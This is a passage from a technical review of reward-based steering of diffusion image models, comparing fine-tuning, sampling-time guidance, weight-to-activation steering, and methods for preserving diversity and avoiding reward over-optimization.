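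Fine-tuning also did better in Zhao, Uehara and colleagues (2024), *Adding Conditional Control to Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, where the task was to produce images in a requested range of file sizes. They trained a classifier to predict the range and used its log-probability as the reward, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a KL penalty by backpropagating through the classifier. The fine-tuned model hit the requested range more often than SVDD, sequential Monte Carlo or guidance with the clean estimate. In a harder test that combined file size with aesthetic score, the model was over 90 percent accurate even for images of at most 70 kilobytes with an aesthetic score of at least 5.7, which the base model rarely produces.

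Zhao and colleagues consider a strict comparison between fine-tuning and sampling-time methods infeasible. An equal computing budget is hard to define because the training compute per image depends on how many images the user will eventually generate. Zhao and colleagues also applied their method to biological sequence design, but image results are a poor guide to results on molecules and proteins, where good samples may be much rarer. Li and colleagues report docking and RNA results, but they compare guidance and selection methods with each other and not with a fine-tuned model.

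A natural way to compare two fine-tuning methods is to give each the same number of reward queries. Black and colleagues compared DDPO with the published DPOK results at 20,000 queries, using four prompts and ImageReward as the reward. DDPO did better on all four prompts. Part of its lead may be due to its lack of a KL penalty, which DPOK uses to keep the model close to the base model and which can reduce the reward.

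### When training pays for itself

Fine-tuning becomes cheaper than guidance once the number of images exceeds

training time / extra time that guidance adds per image

With the figures from the DDPO experiment, generating 20,000 training images at 4 seconds each takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours on one A100. Universal guidance adds about 116 seconds per image, so after about 690 images it has added as much time as generating the training images took.

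This estimate leaves out the gradient updates. DDPO trains on all 50 denoising steps of each image, and a backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the updates should take about three times as long as generating the images. Including them raises the total to 320,000 seconds and the break-even point to about 2,800 images.

The reported hardware allows a rough check. Black and colleagues needed about four hours to reach 50,000 images on the 32 chips of a TPU v4-64 slice. At that rate, 20,000 images take about 51 chip-hours, including the updates. If one chip is about as fast as an A100, the break-even point is about 1,600 images.

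The aesthetic predictor is fast, so the estimate can ignore the reward queries. A slow reward could favor fine-tuning, because guidance queries the reward at least once per denoising step for every image. If each query took one second, fine-tuning would take 20,000 seconds longer, and each guided image with 50 steps would take at least 50 seconds longer. Counting only generation and queries, the break-even point would fall from 690 images to about 600.

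Using guidance that takes less compute has a much larger effect. In the table, DDPO's training compute and Stable Diffusion's 4 seconds per image stay fixed while the sampling-time method changes.

| Sampling-time method | Extra time per image | Break-even, without updates | Break-even, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal guidance | 116 s | 690 images | 2,800 images |
| Best-of-4 | 12 s | 6,700 images | 27,000 images |
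| Guidance that triples sampling time, as RadAG does | 8 s | 10,000 images | 40,000 images |

SLCD adds almost nothing to the time it takes to generate each image, so DDPO's speed advantage would hardly matter. But training SLCD's aesthetic classifier took about as many images as DDPO used here.

The computation needed for training varies just as widely. Xie and colleagues trained HyperAlign for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 8 GPU-hours, about the time it takes to generate 178 images with DyMO or 240 with FreeDoM. At the other extreme, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) fine-tuned the same base model for 300 rounds of 3,840 images, or 1.15 million images per run. At 3 seconds per image, generating them would take as long as the computation FreeDoM adds for about 30,000 images.

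All of these figures measure time and exclude differences in reward. They are also for one reward and one successful training run. Training takes proportionally longer for a user who needs ten rewards or has to repeat the run several times to find good settings.

### Adjusting the strength after training

A fine-tuned model normally has a fixed strength of steering. Reinforcement Learning Guidance makes it adjustable by combining the fine-tuned model with the base model during sampling (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*). At each step, the sampler runs both models and uses the velocity

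(1 − w) · u_base(x_t, t) + w · u_tuned(x_t, t)

Setting w to 0 gives the base model and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Values in between weaken the steering, and values above 1 strengthen it beyond what the training produced. The same formula works for both scores and predicted noise.

If fine-tuning reached the reward-tilted distribution exactly, the mixture has a simple interpretation. Mixing the scores corresponds to multiplying powers of the two distributions:

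p_base(x)^(1−w) · p_tuned(x)^w ∝ p_base(x) · exp(w · r(x)/α)

This is the tilted distribution with α/w in place of α. For the base model that produces a striking image 10 percent of the time, fine-tuning at α = 1 raises this share to 23 percent. Setting w = 2 then raises it to 45 percent, the same as fine-tuning at α = 0.5.

Jin and colleagues point out two gaps in this argument. First, the mixed score is generally not the score of the correct noisy distribution at every step, which is also true of classifier-free guidance. Second, methods such as GRPO don't have the tilted distribution as their optimum. So w is a useful control in practice, but it doesn't correspond exactly to a particular α.

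The method was tested on a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fine-tuned with Flow-GRPO to write text correctly. The aesthetic score was not part of the reward.

| w | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.543 | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.785 | 5.28 |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 0.886 | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 0.910 | 5.13 |
| 2.8 | 0.930 | 5.00 |

At w = 0.4, the model keeps 71 percent of the gain in accuracy, with 60 percent of the loss in aesthetics. Raising w above 1 adds some accuracy, but each further gain comes with a larger loss in aesthetics.

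How much raising w above 1 helps depends on how much room for improvement the training left. A model with a GenEval score of 93.2 improved only to 94.4, at w = 1.4. Diffusion-DPO had raised the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 20.03 to 20.39, and w = 2.4 raised it to 20.56, a further gain almost half as large as the first. The largest effect was on a DDPO model trained to produce small files, whose compression ratio fell from 0.45 to 0.18 at w = 1.6. Setting w too high can lose most of the gain. For a model trained to produce large files, the ratio rose from 1.35 to 1.43 at w = 1.6 but was only 1.37 at w = 3.

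The method needs no training and no reward queries, so it also works for black-box rewards. But it requires both models at every step, which roughly doubles the sampling computation and loses part of fine-tuning's speed advantage. A service could instead use the method to find a good strength, then fine-tune a single model to match it.

### Guiding with the critic from training

Some policy-gradient methods train a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a noisy sample. The critic estimates a value function, so its gradient can later guide sampling. Liang and colleagues built their critic from a copy of the diffusion model, adding a few layers that output a single number. This critic takes the noisy latent as input, without decoding an image.

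The critic trains with PPO alongside the generator, on the generator's own samples, so it learns about the kinds of noisy samples it will later evaluate, as SLCD's classifier does. It estimates the plain average reward, like Li and colleagues' value networks. Training only the critic for a short initial stage raised the final GenEval score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.54 to 0.64.

The critic was useful even before any guidance. Liang and colleagues compared their method with DDPO and GRPO. All three generated the same number of images per round for 300 rounds. Each score in the table comes from a model trained on the reward being measured. Sampling did not use classifier-free guidance, which is why the base models score so low.

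| Method | HPSv2.1, SD 1.5 | GenEval, SD 1.5 | HPSv2.1, SD 3.5 Medium | GenEval, SD 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.156 | 0.175 | 0.201 |
| DDPO | 0.275 | 0.546 | 0.225 | training failed |
| GRPO | 0.378 | 0.589 | 0.360 | 0.962 |
| PPO with critic | 0.391 | 0.639 | 0.364 | 0.976 |

To guide the fine-tuned model, the sampler adds a multiple of the critic's gradient at every step. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, this raised the score further on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a single guided image scored higher than the best of several unguided images from the same fine-tuned model (best-of-N). On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, guidance scored lower than best-of-N but higher than sequential Monte Carlo. Generating several guided images and keeping the best gave the highest scores on both models.

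Liang and colleagues emphasize that guidance needs only one sample, while best-of-N needs several. But each guided step also needs a forward and a backward pass through a critic about as large as the generator. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, a guided image requires about four times the computation of an unguided one, so the fair comparison is with best-of-4.

A critic learns from reward values alone, so this approach should also work for black-box rewards. The steering tests used HPSv2.1, CLIP and PickScore, which are all differentiable, so they don't show how well the critic's gradient works for a black-box reward such as GenEval. Users who already train with a critic can try this approach with little effort, because they have the network when the run ends.

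### Transferring the shift to a stronger model

Fine-tuning a large model with reinforcement learning is expensive, and each new version of the model needs another run. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, fine-tune a small model instead and apply the resulting change to a larger one. Their method, AlignGraft, samples from the large model with the velocity

u_large + w · (u_small,tuned − u_small)

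where all three velocities are for the same noisy sample and step. If the large model and the small base model are the same, the formula becomes Reinforcement Learning Guidance.

The difference in parentheses cancels what the two small models share and leaves the effect of fine-tuning. In terms of distributions, the method multiplies the large model's distribution by (p_small,tuned/p_small)^w, which is used in place of exp(w · r/α). All the models must share a latent space and noise process, and the small models must give sensible predictions for the noisy samples that the large model reaches.

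The small model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 2.5 billion parameters, and the large one was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8 billion. Flow-GRPO had raised the small model's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.93. Adding the small model's shift to the large model at w = 2 raised the large model's score from 0.68 to 0.90. The position score improved most, from 0.28 to 0.91, and the counting score rose from 0.67 to 0.84.

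On this test, the small fine-tuned model is still better than the large steered one, and it takes less compute to run. The transfer is worthwhile only if the large model has other strengths that the user wants to keep. Results for a small model fine-tuned on PickScore suggest that it can have such strengths. On HPSv2.1, which was not the training reward, the small fine-tuned model scored 0.332, the large base model 0.307 and the large steered model 0.336. The main comparison does not include a large model fine-tuned on the same reward, so it doesn't show how much reward is lost by steering the large model instead of fine-tuning it.

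Extra computation in sampling offsets part of the saving in training. Each sampling step runs two 2.5-billion-parameter models alongside the 8-billion-parameter one, which adds roughly 60 percent to the computation, judging by parameter counts. The increase is smaller when the gap in size is larger. Two video models with 1.3 billion parameters each add about 19 percent to the computation of a 14-billion-parameter model. In that case, the transfer raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.229 to 0.284, slightly above the small fine-tuned model's 0.278.

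AlignGraft also worked between two models of equal size. Taking the shift from a fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev and adding it to FLUX.1-Krea, a separately trained relative, produced 70 percent of the original gain in HPSv2.1. The best strength varied by reward. For preference and composition rewards on Stable Diffusion 3.5, it was between about 2 and 4, and scores fell at higher values.

### How much of the gain is a constant shift

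Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effect on the internal activations differs for every prompt and every part of the image. In November 2026, Meral, Oktay and colleagues found in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* that most of the reward gain doesn't require this variation. They froze the base model and added fixed vectors to the outputs of its layers. The vectors depend on the layer, whether the denoising step is early or late, and a few similar settings, but they are the same for every prompt and random seed.

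They fitted the vectors by adjusting them until the frozen base model predicted nearly the same velocities as a fine-tuned model. This fitting did not use the reward. The vectors reproduced 90.0 to 96.3 percent of the gain in reward on six image models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, and 89.8 and 111.9 percent on two video models. Averaging the changes in activations instead reproduced only 22 percent of the gain for written text and 12 percent for GenEval.

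A constant vector can have different effects on different prompts because the frozen layers combine it with information about the prompt. Meral and colleagues traced much of the effect in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to the text information that the image part of the network receives through its attention layers. When they replaced this information with the base model's, only 21 percent of the vectors' gain in text accuracy remained. The same replacement left the fine-tuned model with 26 percent of its gain, so weight changes and constant vectors seem to act by the same route.

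The result also held for prompts that the base model usually gets wrong. Meral and colleagues selected GenEval prompts that the base model had failed with three random seeds, then tested a fourth seed. The base model succeeded on 15 percent of these prompts. Fine-tuning added 64 percentage points, and the vectors reproduced 98 percent of that gain. They interpret this to mean that reinforcement learning mostly steers a model toward things it can already do, even if it seldom does them.

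Reinforcement learning can also train the vectors directly, as an alternative to ordinary fine-tuning. Meral and colleagues froze every original weight and trained the vectors with Flow-GRPO. The reward gain was 104.6 percent of the ordinary fine-tuned model's for written text and 103.6 percent for PickScore. In pairwise comparisons, 25 raters chose images made with the vectors about as often as the fully fine-tuned model's images, and chose them over the base model's 62 to 65 percent of the time.

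The vectors have 290,000 parameters, compared with 18.8 million for the LoRA matrices that Flow-GRPO normally trains. A service could therefore store a separate set of about 0.6 megabytes for each reward and switch between sets from one image to the next. The vectors add almost no computation to sampling. Multiplying them by a constant changes the strength of the steering without a second model, although the main results all use the strength from training. The break-even point hardly changes, however, because training still requires generating and scoring just as many images.

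The finding may not extend to every kind of fine-tuning, since all eight models had been trained with policy gradients. Constant vectors did less well with models fine-tuned on example pictures to draw a person absent from their earlier training data. For six fictional people, the vectors reproduced 68 to 83 percent of the gain in likeness, and LoRA matrices with the same number of parameters did better.

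## Keeping diversity and avoiding over-optimization

A steered model can lose diversity, so that its images become more alike. It can also over-optimize, so that the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. The two problems often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, a model may draw the same excellent portrait every time, or it may produce a wide variety of images that score well but make no sense.

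### Diversity that the objective gives up

Suppose a prompt can lead to a painting or a photograph. The base model produces both equally often, and the reward is 1 for a painting and 0 for a photograph. The reward-tilted distribution multiplies the odds of a painting by exp(1/α), with these results:

| Setting | Paintings | Photographs | Chance that four images are all of one kind |
|---|---|---|---|
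| Base model | 50% | 50% | 13% |
| α = 1 | 73% | 27% | 29% |
| α = 0.25 | 98% | 2% | 93% |
| No KL penalty | 100% | 0% | 100% |

So some loss of diversity is part of the objective. At α = 0.25, even a perfect algorithm would show most users four paintings. Someone who wants more photographs has to raise α or change the reward.

Without a penalty, the size of the reward difference doesn't affect the optimum. If a painting scored only 0.1 more than a photograph, the tilted distribution at α = 1 would contain about 52 percent paintings, but the unpenalized optimum would still be all paintings. Selection by rank also ignores the size of the difference. Best-of-4 returns a photograph only when all four candidates are photographs, which happens 6 percent of the time, whether the difference in reward is 1 or 0.001.

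The rest of the diversity loss comes from the method. KL-penalized fine-tuning minimizes KL(p ‖ p_tilt), where p is the model's distribution. This divergence is large when the model produces images that the target lacks, but it can stay small when the model omits images that the target contains. At α = 1, a model that makes only paintings has a divergence of 0.31 from the tilted distribution, while the divergence in the other direction, KL(p_tilt ‖ p), is infinite. In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) attribute the collapse of diversity in reinforcement learning to this "mode-seeking" objective combined with training on the model's own samples. Once photographs are rare in those samples, training has little chance to restore them. Both divergences are zero at the exact target, so the direction matters only when training stops early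 or the network cannot represent the target.

### Precision and recall under guidance

For classifier guidance, Dhariwal and Nichol measured the loss of diversity with precision and recall. Both compare images using features from a neural network. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region occupied by real images. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated images, so it drops when the model stops producing some kinds of image. The table gives results for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. The conditional model takes the class as an input even without guidance.

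| Model | Guidance scale | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | none | 0.69 | 0.63 | 10.94 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 4.59 |
| Conditional | 10 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 9.11 |
| Unconditional | none | 0.61 | 0.63 | 26.21 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 33.03 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 12.00 |

At a guidance scale of 1, recall fell for the conditional model but not for the unconditional one. This agrees with the theory, in which guiding an unconditional model at scale 1 gives the ordinary distribution of each class. The conditional model is already trained to sample from that distribution, so guidance multiplies it by the classifier's probability a second time and favors the most recognizable images.

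Larger scales strengthen this preference. Suppose a classifier gives the label "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a typical dog and 0.6 for an unusual one, and the two are equally common. Multiplying their frequencies by these probabilities leaves the unusual dog with 40 percent of the images, while multiplying by the tenth powers leaves it with 2 percent. The clean-estimate shortcut can narrow the distribution further, as it did in Dandapanthula and Boffi's Gaussian example.

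Much of this change doesn't show up in FID. The conditional model's FID is similar without guidance and at guidance scale 10, although recall falls by half. Precision can rise without reducing recall. When Dhariwal and Nichol generated smaller images and enlarged them with a second diffusion model, precision rose from 0.69 to 0.72 and recall stayed at 0.63.

### Rewards that DDPO exploited

Black and colleagues give two examples of over-optimization with policy gradients. In one, the reward was a large file size, and the model eventually stopped drawing anything recognizable and produced high-frequency noise. Noise earned a high reward because JPEG compresses it badly and the reward did not require the picture to show an animal.

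In the other example, the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the reward came from the vision-language model LLaVA. The fine-tuned model learned to write the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA's output followed the writing, a known weakness of vision-language models. A more accurate reward model could fix this, but it would not help with the file-size reward, which already measured exactly what it was supposed to.

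Over-optimization can also be less visible. When Black and colleagues compared their method with DPOK, they trained on ImageReward but also tracked the LAION aesthetic score. The images still looked good after 20,000 reward queries, but by 25,000 the aesthetic score had dropped for one prompt, "four wolves in the park".

### Several methods in one experiment

Kim, Kim and Park (2025) argue in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* that fine-tuning often over-optimizes the reward, whereas approximate guidance does not raise it enough. Particle methods are meant to avoid both problems. One of them, the paper's DAS sampler, uses sequential Monte Carlo with tempering, which gradually strengthens the reward's influence during sampling.

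Lee and colleagues compared DAS with their own method, DAV, and three fine-tuning methods, including TDPO, a reinforcement-learning method designed to reduce over-optimization. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the base model, 40 animals as prompts, and the LAION aesthetic score as the reward. They used ImageReward only as a check. LPIPS is a distance between images based on a neural network's features, so a higher average means more varied images. The results are averages over three random seeds.

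| Method | Aesthetic score (reward) | LPIPS | ImageReward (check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

DAS and DRaFT happened to reach the same reward, but DAS kept the base model's LPIPS while DRaFT lost almost a third of it. This LPIPS is an average over all pairs of images, and with 40 prompts only about one pair in 40 shares a prompt. If all the images for each prompt became identical, the average would fall by only about 0.02. DRaFT's much larger drop must mean that images of different animals became more alike, and Lee and colleagues found repetitive backgrounds in the images from DDPO and DRaFT. DAS's LPIPS of 0.65 is almost no evidence of whether its images of a single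 animal vary. The ImageReward averages are also unreliable for the fine-tuned models, with standard deviations of 1.01 for DDPO and 0.64 for DRaFT.

Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared more methods in *SwiftExplorer*, again on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but with PickScore as the reward and more complex prompts. SwiftExplorer is an addition to gradient-guided methods such as DyMO. The Inception Score and TCE, an entropy computed from CLIP embeddings, are two other common measures of diversity.

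| Method | PickScore (reward) | LPIPS | Inception Score | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.48 | 0.654 | 23.79 | 38.05 |
| DPOK | 20.97 | 0.641 | 22.52 | 39.35 |
| DDPO | 21.79 | 0.629 | 20.01 | 39.18 |
| DRaFT | 22.52 | 0.572 | 20.10 | 37.85 |
| DyMO | 22.79 | 0.627 | 20.97 | 39.29 |
| DAS | 22.34 | 0.625 | 21.01 | 39.19 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 22.56 | 0.650 | 23.76 | 39.42 |
| DyMO with SwiftExplorer | 22.91 | 0.654 | 23.71 | 39.37 |

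At nearly the same PickScore, Feynman–Kac steering kept almost all of the base model's LPIPS, while DRaFT lost the most. DyMO lost about as much as DDPO but gained 75 percent more reward. DAS lost as much as DyMO here, so its perfect result in the other experiment does not hold for every reward and set of prompts. Jain and colleagues note that resampling can itself reduce diversity.

The measures give conflicting results on whether steering reduces diversity. LPIPS fell for nearly every method, while TCE rose for every method except DRaFT. The Inception Score is the weakest evidence of the three because it doesn't measure variety within a class. Dhariwal and Nichol note that a model that memorizes a small part of its training data can still score well on it.

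The two experiments suggest that particle methods keep more diversity than DRaFT at a similar reward, but it remains unclear whether policy gradients lose more diversity than guidance at the same reward. Neither experiment compared guidance, particle methods and reinforcement learning under equal conditions. The policy-gradient methods reached lower rewards than the sampling methods, the computing budgets differed, and each team was testing its own method.

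### Fine-tuning on the results of a search

DAV tries to combine the diversity of a particle method with the speed of a fine-tuned model. Each round has two steps:

1. Search for good samples with the current model. The sampler chooses among several candidates at every denoising step, as SVDD does, and uses the reward's gradient to propose them if there is one.
2. Train the model to make the runs found by the search more likely.

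The training step minimizes KL(search results ‖ model), which becomes infinite if the model can no longer produce a kind of image that the search found. DAV reached a higher aesthetic score than DDPO or DRaFT and kept more diversity. The repeated search is essential, because the aesthetic score did not rise when Lee and colleagues trained only on search results from the original model or reweighted ordinary samples instead of searching. Searching again while sampling from the fine-tuned model raised the score from 8.04 to 9.18 with no further loss of diversity, as measured by LPIPS, but this makes sampling slow again.

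Diversity still fell from 0.65 to 0.53, partly because each round tilts the previous model instead of the base model. With exact updates at α = 1, the share of paintings in the first example would be 73 percent after one round, then 88, 95 and 98 percent after the next three. Four rounds at α = 1 are equivalent to one at α = 0.25, so the number of rounds matters as much as α. A penalty for departing from the base model limits this drift.

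### Does a KL penalty do more than early stopping?

Black and colleagues examined the images and picked the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate, rather than using a KL penalty. They justify this by citing research suggesting that a KL penalty may be equivalent to stopping early, in which case the penalty's extra computation would be unnecessary.

In the painting example, the two approaches give the same result. Training without a penalty moves the share of paintings from 50 toward 100 percent, so stopping at 73 percent gives exactly the tilted distribution for α = 1.

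With three kinds of image, stopping a plain policy gradient early does not recover the tilted distribution. Suppose 50 percent of the base model's images score 0, while 45 percent are oil paintings and 5 percent are woodcuts, all of which score 1. Tilting preserves the nine-to-one ratio of oil paintings to woodcuts, so when 90 percent of the images score 1, woodcuts make up 9 percent of the total. A plain policy gradient strengthens common successes faster than rare ones. In a simple model with one adjustable log-probability per kind, woodcuts make up only 3.5 percent of the total by the time 90 percent of the images score 1.

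A penalty doesn't rule out exploitation. Suppose one in a million of the base model's images exploits a flaw in the reward and scores one point more than all the others. At α = 0.1, such images make up 2 percent of the tilted distribution. At α = 0.05, they make up 99.8 percent. Over-optimization can therefore appear suddenly as the penalty weakens, which makes α hard to choose. Users normally train several models with different penalty strengths, but *DeRaDiff* approximates other strengths during sampling instead.

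Experimental support for the penalty is mixed. Fan and colleagues trained DPOK with and without it on the prompt "A green colored rabbit". With the penalty, both ImageReward and the aesthetic score were high, while some images from the model trained without it had over-saturated colors and unnatural shapes. But the test used only one prompt, and it does not show whether an earlier checkpoint of the unpenalized model would have been just as good.

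A rough comparison using DAV's results suggests that the penalty preserved no more diversity, as measured by LPIPS, than early stopping would have. Adding the penalty reduced the aesthetic score from 8.04 to 6.99 and raised LPIPS from 0.53 to 0.58. If LPIPS falls linearly as the aesthetic score rises, DAV without the penalty would also have had an LPIPS of 0.58 when its aesthetic score passed 6.99. ImageReward was higher with the penalty (1.13 against 0.95), but that difference is smaller than the standard deviation between DAV's runs.

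The best evidence that a KL penalty can do more than early stopping is that adjoint matching produces more diverse samples than DRaFT-1 at almost the same HPSv2 score. But the two methods differ in more than the penalty, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. Adding a KL penalty to an otherwise unchanged method may therefore bring little benefit over using an earlier checkpoint, while a method built around the tilted distribution can do better. Early stopping also takes fewer training runs to tune, because a single run produces many checkpoints.

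### Rewarding diversity directly

Diversity can also be part of the reward, but then the model can exploit that part too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DivRL*, fine-tuned FLUX.1 Kontext to create new pictures of a subject from a reference photograph. Such models often copy the subject's pose along with its appearance. The diversity reward measured how much the internal layout of the subject differed from the reference:

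d = 1 − correlation(M_ref, M_new)

Each matrix M records how similar every part of the subject is to every other part, according to features from a diffusion model.

With d as the only reward, some images no longer showed the same subject, since an unrelated object also has a different layout. Wang and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. The first stage used d alone to encourage new poses. The second subtracted a penalty when an identity score v, the share of matching regions that look alike, fell below 0.5:

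reward = d − 5 · (0.5 − v)²

An image with v = 0.45 loses only 0.01, while one with v = 0.3 loses 0.2. Similarity above 0.5 does not increase the reward, so training does not push the model to copy the reference more closely.

| Training | Identity score | Diversity, training measure | Diversity, different features | Overlap of outlines (lower is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.605 | 0.659 | 0.433 | 0.694 |
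| Identity only | 0.688 | 0.608 | 0.383 | 0.757 |
| Diversity only | 0.562 | 0.704 | 0.489 | 0.634 |
| Both, in two stages | 0.614 | 0.689 | 0.453 | 0.694 |

The two-stage method kept the subject's identity and, by the measure used in training, two thirds of the diversity gain. When Wang and colleagues computed the same formula with features from another network, the method kept only about a third of the gain, and the overlap of outlines did not improve. All three measures compare each image with the reference, not with the other generated images, so a model that always drew the subject in the same new pose could score well on them.

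### Reward hacking with frozen weights

Leaving the model's weights unchanged does not prevent over-optimization. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied it in noise optimization, a more aggressive relative of gradient guidance. Noise optimization generates an image, computes the reward's gradient with respect to the random noise used in sampling, adjusts the noise and generates the image again. Zhai and colleagues repeated this 50 times.

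An existing version, DNO, includes a penalty that keeps the noise close to ordinary Gaussian noise. When the prompt asked for a fly and the reward was the aesthetic score, DNO produced a high-scoring image with no fly. When the reward was darkness, the images became almost black and a requested white cat disappeared. When the reward was small file size, the images became nearly blank.

Zhai and colleagues explain that controlling the noise is not enough because a tiny change in it can produce a very different image. MIRA instead penalizes changes in the images' distribution. If z_0 is the original noise, z is the optimized noise and s is the model's score function, it minimizes

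−r(x_0) + β · [S(z_0) − S(z)], where S(z) = Σ_t σ_t² ‖s(x_t)‖² along the run that starts from z

Zhai and colleagues present the term in brackets as a stand-in for a KL divergence, but it is a loose one because, unlike a KL divergence, it can be negative.

MIRA still does better on independent measures. CMMD, a distance between two sets of images based on CLIP embeddings, was 0.063 between MIRA's images and the base model's, compared with 0.281 between DNO's and the base model's. In a study with 100 participants on Stable Diffusion 1.5, people preferred MIRA's images in 80 percent of comparisons, although those images had lower aesthetic scores. On SDXL, with HPSv2 as the reward, the figure was only 56 percent.

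When each method had the same time per image and the reward was the aesthetic score, MIRA won 58 percent of comparisons against Feynman–Kac steering and 38 percent against DAS. These tests used 45 prompts, so the standard error is about 7 percentage points and neither result is clearly different from 50 percent.

*Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) attributes over-optimization to adjusting pixels or latents directly, as most sampling-time methods do. Pixels and latents have many dimensions and little structure, so noise-like changes can raise the reward without changing what the image shows. The paper proposes optimizing the embedding of the empty prompt, which classifier-free guidance uses, so that any change has to pass through the model's text input.

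SwiftExplorer is designed to restore diversity to gradient guidance. Early in sampling, it adds random noise to create several candidates and keeps the one with the highest reward. Later, it penalizes large changes, and it skips any guidance step that fails to raise the reward. Adding it to DyMO brought LPIPS back to the base model's level and slightly raised PickScore. Adding noise without the other components also restored LPIPS, but PickScore fell from 22.79 to 22.12. On Stable Diffusion 3, however, adding SwiftExplorer to plain gradient guidance raised the reward but reduced diversity, with LPIPS falling from 0.636 to 0.614.

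### How to check a steered model

The easiest check for over-optimization is a reward that wasn't used in the steering. If possible, it should come from a different kind of network, so PickScore is not an ideal check on HPSv2 or the LAION predictor, because all three build on CLIP. The result also depends on the prompts. In Yan and colleagues' main test, DDPO raised PickScore by 1.3 points but ImageReward only from 0.18 to 0.20. On a set of more realistic prompts, it raised ImageReward from 0.23 to 0.68. A check on easy prompts can therefore miss a problem that users will encounter.

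If no second scorer exists, the user can make one by splitting the data. For a DNA design task, Lee and colleagues trained two predictors of a sequence's activity on separate parts of a dataset, then used one as the reward and the other to evaluate the results. Predictors trained in the same way can still make the same mistakes, so the researchers also used an independently trained classifier for a different biological property.

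Human raters can notice problems that no scorer was built to detect, but they cannot tell from comparing two single images that a model always draws the same picture. Fan and colleagues showed raters two sets of four images and asked separately about quality and match to the prompt. Adding a question about variety would test diversity as well.

Measuring recall requires a reference set that covers the full range of desirable images. For a text-to-image model, images from the base model can serve as the reference, as in Zhai and colleagues' CMMD test, which used 20 images for each of 45 prompts. With this reference, recall also drops when steering removes images that the user wanted to remove, such as ugly ones.

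The average distance between images generated for the same prompt measures diversity without a reference set, and it is the measure closest to the variety a user sees when asking for several images. When comparing methods, the prompts, number of images and strength of classifier-free guidance should be the same, since guidance itself reduces diversity. Someone has to look at the images too, because artifacts and wrong objects can also increase the distance.

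One measurement of reward and diversity rarely shows which method is better, since most methods can trade one for the other. It is more informative to plot a curve for each method, with one point per guidance scale, penalty strength or training checkpoint, and compare diversity where the rewards are equal. Dhariwal and Nichol plotted precision and recall this way to compare classifier guidance with BigGAN-deep, an older image generator with its own setting for trading diversity against quality. Guidance was better only up to a certain precision, so a comparison at one setting could have favored either model. For fine-tuned models, the curve should also include several training runs, because one run may collapse at a reward that another reaches without collapsing.
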